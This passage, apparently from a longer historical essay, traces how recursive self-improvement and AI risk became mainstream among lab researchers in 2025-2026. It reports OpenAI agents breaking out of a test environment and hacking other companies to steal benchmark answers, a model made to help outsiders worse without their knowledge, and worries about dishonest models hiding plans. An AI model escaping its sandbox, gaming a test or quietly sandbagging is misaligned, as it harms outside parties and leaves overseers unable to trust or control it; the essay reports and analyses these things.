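In April 2025, ICLR, the conference that had published Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's paper, hosted a workshop on models that improve by training on data they or other models generate. The organisers, Setlur, Kang and colleagues, did not use the word "recursive" in their title, *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, and presented such training as a way round the shortage of good new text on the internet.

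A year later, a new workshop had recursive self-improvement in its title. It was again held at ICLR, in Rio de Janeiro on April 26, 2026, though Field and colleagues place it at ICML, another large conference. Its organisers wrote in the programme of ICLR (2026) that recursive self-improvement was "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". They wanted to discuss it "without hand-waving" and asked for "loops that actually get better — and can show it". Machine learning researchers usually make these demands for a method and a measurement. Tencent and Meta sponsored the event, and the organising committee included Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had long worked on programs that rewrite themselves.

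The organisers accepted 110 papers, according to ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026). Some were about AI doing AI research. For example, PostTrainBench, presented in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), tests whether AI agents can do post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. Other papers had much smaller aims, such as giving AI agents better memory or building agents that improve the look of academic presentations.

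"Recursive self-improvement" therefore meant something much weaker at the workshop than in the classic scenario. An agent that keeps notes on its failed attempts and reads them before trying again has improved itself, but it has not become better at making improvements, a distinction Walsh drew in 2017. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), uses the term for everything from a model revising its own answer to AI conducting AI research. A researcher can work on models that revise their own answers without taking a position on whether AI conducting AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

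The workshop does show that people at a major conference were no longer embarrassed by the phrase. In 2012, supporters of the Singularity Institute had worried that the word "Singularity" in its name was enough to make a researcher stop reading. The workshop's rules barred papers written by AI, which suggests that the organisers did not think AI could yet improve itself without human researchers.

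### Anthropic's essay

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported under the headline "Intelligence explosion". On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Clark and Marina Favaro set out the company's evidence.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Favaro and Clark expected the true figure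 to be somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The research results show the same division as the interviews. Claude was very good at carrying out experiments that others had specified. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. A model from May 2025 made the program about 3 times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another project, AI agents designed their own experiments on a safety problem and did far better than two human researchers did in a week. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

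Favaro and Clark also tried to measure Claude's judgement. They collected 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the AI's suggestion 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it did so only about 20 percent of the time. If good researchers choose well nine times out of ten, these figures imply the AI would have the better idea about a quarter of the time, which would make it useful to researchers but a poor replacement for them.

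The essay describes three possible futures. In one, progress levels off, which Favaro and Clark considered unlikely. In another, AI does most of the work while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Favaro and Clark thought Anthropic was probably heading for this outcome, and noted that human code review had already become a bottleneck. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and small faults in today's models might grow with each generation until people lose control.

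For that reason, Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. They thought this would require several leading labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and prove to one another that they had stopped. Proving it would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The headline in Fortune was stronger than the essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause.

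Clark told Axios that the best approach was to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest. The company was therefore trying to make the subject ordinary, using charts of its own engineers' work.

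### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test by stealing the answers. The 2016 example of a cleaning robot that disables its camera to stop seeing dirt shows the same fault. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused training its models.

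A week later, on July 28, employees of frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They found it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control. They said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

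The number of signers rose quickly at first:

| Date in 2026 | Signers |
|---|---|
| July 28 | 1,134 |
| July 29 | 1,224 |
| July 30 | 1,273 |
| August 2 | 1,324 |

The first figure comes from a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the third comes from Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). The second and fourth come from Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

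On the first day, the signers included 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, and three chief scientists: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta's AI division and John Schulman of Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

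Several signers had objected to parts of the classic scenario or avoided it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first two authors were Amodei and Chris Olah, set superintelligence aside as too speculative. Rohin Shah had expected AI to advance without a sudden jump, and Boaz Barak had made the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares. They could all sign without changing their minds because the statement contains no takeover story and does not mention extinction, superintelligence, nanotechnology or even recursive self-improvement.

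According to Mowshowitz, this was deliberate and let people support the request without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The word "pacing" also avoided the associations of "pause" and "shutdown", and the signers asked only for preparations. Signers left 70 comments on the first day, expressing widely different opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival depended on slowing the race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

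Signing the statement still committed people to more than the 2015 open letter had, because signers had to agree that automated research might make AI progress accelerate out of control.

The signatures are weaker evidence about machine learning researchers as a group. The list includes recruiters, salespeople and programme managers. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask that the signers made up 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are based on LinkedIn headcounts, which include employees who know nothing about training AI. Many employees may never have seen the statement, and others may have agreed with it but preferred to stay out of politics. The share was clearly much higher among the most senior scientists.

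### Why the subject became ordinary

The signers usually cited what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team at Anthropic that trains the models underlying Claude, wrote that the models did more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had stopped writing code within a year. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing a day in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026).

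This explanation fits the timing of 2026 well, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. But it doesn't fully explain the 2025 interviews. Lab researchers were already discussing recursive improvement regularly then, though AI systems had "not yet been able to recursively improve", as Field and colleagues put it. The researchers had seen AI improve very quickly, but AI had produced hardly any of that progress itself. Like Good and Yudkowsky, they were extrapolating, but from much better data.

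The difference between labs and universities may come from who chooses to work at the labs, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers believe an intelligence explosion is likely. If half the believers and a tenth of the others take jobs at frontier labs, 56 percent of lab researchers will be believers, compared with 12 percent of the rest. Most people at each place will then find that most of their colleagues agree with them.

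Some of the signers had made such moves. Joe Carlsmith and Sam Bowman, two of the writers whose introductions to AI safety Gates and Burns had tested, both worked at Anthropic by 2026 and had argued that AI was dangerous before they joined. But hiring cannot fully explain what happened in 2026, because Pachocki, Amodei and many other signers had been at the labs for years.

Changes in vocabulary probably made the subject easier to discuss. Two of the 25 interviewees disliked the term "intelligence explosion" but were willing to talk about automating research. Another defended the older word "singularity" but acknowledged that people mocked it. "Automated AI research" describes something companies are trying to achieve, and a manager can include it in a plan without making predictions about humanity's future.

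This explanation doesn't account for the return of the old vocabulary. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Yudkowsky had made recursive self-improvement central to the warnings of the 2000s and 2010s. In September 2026 Willison noticed OpenAI using the abbreviation RSI without explaining it and joked that it was "their new AGI". By then, Fortune (2026) reported, many AI companies were openly pursuing RSI, and some people hoped that, though dangerous, it would produce a breakthrough in alignment. Academics at the Rio workshop used the phrase for narrower methods, but at the labs it meant roughly what Yudkowsky had meant by it. People seem to have accepted the phrase once recursive self-improvement looked feasible, so a better name probably wasn't what made the idea acceptable.

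Commercial interest also helps explain why companies talk about the subject in public. Anthropic published its essay while it was preparing to sell shares. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some navel-gazing and marketing in it, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". In a November video for prospective investors, Anthropic presented its ability to find more efficient ways of training models as an advantage that competitors would struggle to copy. One such discovery might let the company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Anthropic also said in the video that Claude would eventually make these discoveries entirely by itself, faster and faster. In June, the company had given the same prospect as a reason to prepare for a slowdown.

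Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher and teacher, found Anthropic's position inconsistent. He argued in June that a company that wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, and had the best model, should stop using that model for its own research. Anthropic had instead made its new model give outsiders worse help with building frontier AI, without telling them. It abandoned the policy after an outcry from researchers. Willison, who uses such models every day, wrote that the justification still felt "pretty science-fiction".

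Marketing is a less convincing explanation for the July statement. The signers asked for government tools that could one day delay their own products, and 267 of those who signed on the first day withheld their names and so gained no personal publicity. An established company might still welcome rules that also slow its challengers. The signers' comments suggest that many were worried, but worry and self-interest can both be reasons to sign, and it's impossible to tell from a signature how much each contributed.

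None of these explanations relies much on scenarios. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) presents the breach at Hugging Face as background to the statement. It also quotes Krueger, who had helped run the interviews, describing "a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes. People may have learned what to look for from earlier scenarios, and the interviewers did ask participants about AI 2027. But nobody has asked the signers what first made them take automated research seriously.

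### Sceptics in 2026

Outside the labs, some scholars still considered the discussion a product of science fiction. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, traced it to Vinge in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They enjoyed Vinge's novels but called it "a scandal" that a dream of the 1990s was still shaping debate. Their argument is about the idea's origin, so it counts more against the Singularity than against METR's or Anthropic's measurements, which don't depend on Vinge's work.

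Other sceptics began to study recursive self-improvement themselves. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI was comparable to electricity or the internet and that people were wrong to treat it as something like a separate species. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to test claims about it, partly because they have a different model of how AI progresses.

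The quadrant in the title belongs to a chart that sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects on the world. Kapoor and colleagues think that many heads of AI companies, and some of the companies' fiercest critics, take the power seriously but not the obstacles. Both groups expect a superintelligence to sweep the obstacles aside. Other people see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously, and complain that few others do.

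Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years. People who dismiss such obstacles expect AI to cure nearly every disease soon, while those who think the obstacles are permanent see nothing more to discuss once trials come up. Kapoor and colleagues would ask which parts of a trial could safely become faster, and how regulators would have to change.

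Their technical objection is that most tests of automated research use tasks whose results a computer can check. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Favaro and Clark also reported that AI was weak at choosing goals, but pointed out that it had once been bad at other supposedly human skills, such as explaining jokes, and had since become good at them. They also argued that most progress in AI comes from many small improvements rather than flashes of insight, so an AI without much judgement could still speed up progress considerably.

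This disagreement is much narrower than the one between Chollet and Yudkowsky in 2017. Both sides accept that AI helps to build AI and that its weak point is judgement. They disagree about how quickly that weakness will disappear and how much it matters in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, which should make it possible to settle at least the first question.

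### Which parts of the classic scenario gained acceptance

Of the three scenarios, recursive self-improvement gained the most credibility among machine learning researchers. Leading researchers doubted it in 2009, but by 2026 they were running an early version in which people still chose the direction. It is not yet known whether self-improvement can continue without human direction.

Researchers came to see fast takeoff as a possibility worth preparing for, though it was not the common expectation. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Clark's forecast for 2028 was about models training their successors, and he said little in it about speed. If each model took six months to train the next, going from human level to far beyond it might still take several years. Favaro and Clark thought that for most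 people the pace of change would depend on bottlenecks outside the laboratory, since no amount of intelligence would shorten the decades needed to observe a drug's long-term effects or bring forward an election.

The technology expected to be decisive changed almost completely. The signers who named a weapon mostly wrote about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Favaro and Clark do not mention nanotechnology. They expected progress in robotics to follow progress in AI research, which is closer to the factories of AI 2027 than to diamondoid bacteria. Lab staff had just watched an AI break into another company's computers, which was alarming even without a theory about new chemistry.

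Loss of control became a respectable worry, but researchers did not generally picture it as takeover by a single system. Favaro and Clark come close in one sentence, allowing that a self-improving model could come to dominate the world as it spreads through the economy. Most interviewees who worried about a single winner were thinking of a company or country with the best AI. Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the July statement while looking forward to a galaxy shared by many superintelligences.

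## The dispute over choosing milder scenarios

People who want researchers to take AI risk seriously were arguing about whether it was wise to omit scenarios such as extinction and takeover long before the July 2026 statement did so. Some thought researchers would listen to a modest claim much more readily than an alarming one. Others, especially Yudkowsky, feared that people who adjust their message to suit an audience end up misleading it, and eventually themselves.

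### Interesting problems instead of arguments

Dan Hendrycks made the fullest case for adapting the message while he was a doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists technical problems for researchers under four headings: making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering what models do, and reducing hazards in deployment. It justifies the list on the grounds that machine learning systems were growing quickly and people were using them where mistakes have serious consequences.

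The following year, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) explained why the paper had been so restrained in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts for people already worried about AI. They wrote that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They went through many of the same problems again and added the reasons the paper had left out. One problem was how to make a model state only what it holds to be true. Hendrycks and Woodside thought machine learning researchers would readily accept this as a worthwhile goal, but their own main reason for it was that a dishonest model could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it.

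They based this approach on how the field works. Machine learning researchers make progress once somebody turns a vague worry into a benchmark, and the best researchers choose problems that interest them. Many "roll their eyes" when safety comes up, especially if the person raising it has contributed little to the field. By Hendrycks's count, about 2 percent of the papers at NeurIPS in 2021 were about safety, and he and Woodside wanted more than 30 percent. In an opinion piece for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks argued that research relevant only to AGI would not get "enough market share in time". He preferred to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments.

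Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that it matters when researchers start working on safety. New methods in machine learning regularly make old ones useless, so a safety technique from the late 2000s would probably not help with a modern neural network. But researchers can carry their interests from one method to the next. If more people had started working on safety in 2009, more of them would have been professors by 2022, with students of their own. On this view, putting researchers off does lasting damage even if they change their minds later.

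Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that they based their account of researchers' attitudes mainly on Hendrycks's own experience. They also warned that recruits who are not concerned about existential risk may drift towards research on whatever is easiest to measure. Someone who studies honesty only to make chatbots more reliable, for example, has little reason to check whether a method still works on a model that is trying to defeat it. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted people with that concern to keep steering the field.

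### Persuasion and truth

Readers raised similar questions under the post in which Gates and Burns reported researchers' ratings of eight readings. One suggested starting with claims that fit what researchers already believe and letting them discover the more disturbing implications over the following months, an approach this reader compared to a type of propaganda. Another found the suggestion frightening and called the technique "incredibly symmetric", meaning that it would work as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. This second reader wrote that if the arguments for AI risk did not depend on being true, "we should burn them with fire".

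The first reader deleted the reference to propaganda but defended the idea, arguing that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue. The reader would be happy for someone who thought AI posed no existential risk to use the same approach in reverse. The reader also argued that drawing people's attention to a topic, unlike pressing them to accept a conclusion, leaves them free to reach a different one.

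This defence works best when readers can check the opening claims. A researcher who hears that training on human approval rewards convincing mistakes can look up the experiments or run one. A false claim would fail that test, so the technique does not work equally well for true and false claims. But a researcher who confirms that models exploit their raters' mistakes has learned little about whether AI will one day escape human control. A speaker could also choose only the true, checkable facts that point towards danger.

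Much therefore depends on whether anyone who wants the rest of the argument can find it. Hobbhahn usually got to existential risk after half an hour of conversation, so his listeners could judge the whole case. Readers of an academic paper don't get that longer conversation. Hendrycks and Woodside published the omitted reasons, but on a forum that few of the paper's intended readers would have visited.

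Some readers of Gates and Burns's post doubted that a well-liked introduction would achieve much. One guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's essays and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field of research. Another worried that gentler readings might persuade more people but lead them to work on topics with little bearing on existential risk.

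### Twenty-two words about extinction

On May 30, 2023, Hendrycks published a statement about human extinction, a year after explaining why an academic paper had avoided the subject. He was by then director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The center's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short introduction explains that people can find it difficult to speak about the most severe risks and that the statement should make this easier. An announcement on LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming unreasonable.

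The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. No leader from Meta signed. Eric Horvitz, whose AAAI panel had in 2009 reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion, also signed.

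The 2023 statement is mild in that it does not explain how AI could cause extinction, how likely this is or when it might happen. Someone who saw a 1 percent chance of terrorists using AI to design a virus could therefore sign it alongside someone who expected an intelligence explosion. But it is extreme in naming the worst possible outcome, which the 2015 open letter had covered with the word "pitfalls". The 2026 statement describes a mechanism, automated AI research, but does not mention extinction. By 2023, many of the field's leaders were willing to sign a statement that used the word "extinction", but neither text required signatories to endorse an account of how automated AI research would lead to it.

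It is hard to tell how much the brevity helped. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and some signers might have accepted a longer text. People who read a sentence without reasons are persuaded mainly by the names beneath it, so somebody must already have convinced the signers in another way.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky's most detailed attack on moderation was aimed at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI safety and had employed Cotra and Carlsmith as analysts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) complained about two of its reports. Around 2020, Cotra had estimated an even chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, by about 2050. Carlsmith had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky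 thought that both estimates were far too reassuring and that they determined the foundation's funding.

He suspected that the foundation had settled on opinions that would be acceptable to the people whose approval it valued. He admitted that he was an outsider and invited readers to prove him wrong. But he would accept only evidence from before ChatGPT, because afterwards a forecast of powerful AI within 30 years no longer damaged anyone's reputation.

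Yudkowsky compared the situation to a sinking ship. One person is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and a few passengers are starting to listen. Then someone in an expensive suit announces a 10 percent chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week, and says this might well cause real harm. The second speaker appears to support the first but makes the lifeboats seem less urgent. If Yudkowsky is right, a milder scenario makes people take the alarming one less seriously instead of preparing them for it. He also thought that researchers who depended on the foundation's money would learn what it wanted to hear. Both effects could occur without anyone lying, and the people involved might not notice them.

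Several people with inside knowledge of the foundation replied. One researcher, whose institute it had funded, agreed that "30 years and 10 percent" was a fair summary of its views in 2020, but remembered a staff member refusing to give an opinion so that grant recipients would not adopt it. The person who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 had seen at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and considered that ample reason to act urgently. That person had also spent a lot of time on what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained, and added that a trader can make a good decision about a share without a precise forecast of its price.

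If the foundation had been following fashion, it would probably have avoided alarming conclusions until they became acceptable. Tom Davidson's report for the foundation on takeoff speeds, which implied much shorter timelines than Cotra's, appeared two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer on the project said that the basic model had existed since at least December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out. A response to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who had led the foundation, wrote in August 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were under 10 percent or over 90 percent.

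Cotra's forecast was not especially fashionable either. She predicted that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2022, a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million. A foundation that mainly wanted to agree with respectable opinion would have predicted slower progress than Cotra did.

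Yudkowsky had also made his charge against effective altruists in Oxford. Someone who had run a private exercise at Bostrom's Oxford institute in 2017 replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the exercise, eight participants each gave a median date for AGI without seeing the others' answers. The dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034.

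Yudkowsky was not satisfied, since the man in the suit could also tell passengers to prepare for an earlier sinking. The replies show that people with influence over funding took short timelines seriously before ChatGPT, but they cannot show why Cotra published the estimate she did. A forecast between conventional opinion and Yudkowsky's might come from honest uncertainty or from a wish to please both sides.

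People also had other reasons to keep alarming beliefs private. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation, who took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so openly. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

At least one person started from the moderate forecast and reached a more urgent one. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed the numbers he disagreed with and arrived at a median of about 2030. He regards his later work on timelines as building on hers. Yudkowsky objected that a model which can produce either 2030 or 2050 merely reflects people's own intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

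### Did vivid scenarios cost credibility?

Yudkowsky agrees that a bad presentation can damage credibility. He thought the title "AI 2027" would do so when 2027 arrived, and accused the team of seeking short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained in time.

The broader claim is that stories about nanotechnology and overnight takeovers made machine learning researchers dismiss AI risk. If so, more researchers would have taken the danger seriously, or done so sooner, had the same people described it more plainly. The size of this effect depends on how many researchers would have dismissed the risk anyway. Suppose 80 out of 100 researchers dismissed the classic scenario in 2008. If 65 of them would have dismissed any suggestion that AI might escape human control, the vivid details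 explain at most 15 of the 80 dismissals.

There are three main rival explanations, and each makes a different prediction about what a plainer story would have achieved:

| Why researchers dismissed the danger | Effect of a plainer story in 2008 | What would have helped more |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid details put them off | More of them take it seriously | Less exotic examples |
| They disbelieved the basic claim | Little, unless the claim is weaker too | New arguments or data |
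| AI was too weak to seem dangerous | Little | Better AI |
| The speakers had no standing in the field | Little | The same story from a leading researcher |

Researchers' resistance to these scenarios must be due in large part to disbelief. The AAAI panel doubted the intelligence explosion itself, and half the researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey thought that even a version without the vivid details was unlikely to be correct.

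The weakness of AI before ChatGPT also mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky wrote that only ChatGPT "broke the logjam", which implies that nothing he or his milder rivals had said made much difference. Yet researchers' opinions of the argument for an intelligence explosion hardly changed between the surveys before and after ChatGPT. Better AI may have made people more willing to discuss extinction in public before it changed their minds about self-improvement.

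It is harder to tell whether researchers were reacting to the speakers' claims or to their lack of standing. A reader of Gates and Burns's post suggested that researchers find a claim insightful when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, someone passed on a rumour that Open Philanthropy's staff had interviewed many academics, all of whom dismissed MIRI as cranks. Even if the rumour is true, it is unclear whether the academics objected to MIRI's scenarios, its research or its distance from universities.

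In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research, after reviewers had examined five of its best papers and results. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports a consensus that this research was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The foundation counted MIRI's early explanation of the alignment problem in its favour. The following year, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. A commenter claimed that the foundation had kept the first grant small partly because of the signal a larger one would send. If so, MIRI's reputation cost it money, but the documented objections were to its mathematical research, not its scenarios.

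The stigma also affected people whose predictions were not frightening. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, academics avoided talking about AGI because earlier researchers had promised too much, as nuclear fusion researchers had. LeCun scorned Kurzweil, who predicted something close to paradise. Hendrycks and Woodside listed eight reasons why researchers neglected safety, including commercial pressure, optimism about technology and a lack of relevant training. Only one of the eight, respectability, concerned the field's association with people who held strange ideas.

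So vivid details probably mattered, but less. Hobbhahn's conversations went worse when he opened with extinction, and some readers, few of them machine learning researchers, trusted Yudkowsky less after looking up diamondoid bacteria. The effect of a strange example can also depend on who gives it. A researcher may ignore one from a speaker they respect, but take the same example from an unknown writer as confirming a suspicion. Hinton could sign a sentence about extinction without much damage to his reputation, but a doctoral student at a poster session could not count on listeners to be as patient.

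### Recruits

Extreme stories may also have attracted some of the people who later did the technical work. Luke Muehlhauser, who moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, doubted the value of publicity. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credited most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes, rather than to "splashy public communications". This progress included government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, company safety policies and some technical research. But he added that many of those people had been influenced by writings on AI risk years before.

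Hendrycks, the leading advocate of approaching researchers through technical problems, is one example. As a student he was considering a career in finance so that he could give his earnings away, until an acquaintance advised him to go into AI to reduce existential risk. He entered the field because of that argument but later kept it out of his paper. Garfinkel, too, came to the subject through *Superintelligence*.

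Other cases are less clear. In 2016 Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had consulted most on AI, and described them as friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. All three helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year. They knew people who took the classic scenario seriously, but that doesn't show it drew them to the subject. Hendrycks's account mentions existential risk but not nanotechnology or a fast takeoff. Any of these people might have taken up safety a few years later anyway, as AI improved.

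An alarming story could have attracted a few people and repelled many more. Suppose 1,000 researchers heard it, and 50 became committed specialists while the other 950 were put off. Those 50 could start a small field and write papers that the others might accept, but they would be too few to reach the 30 percent of conference papers that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted. To reach that share, they would have to persuade people who had already heard the story and disliked it.
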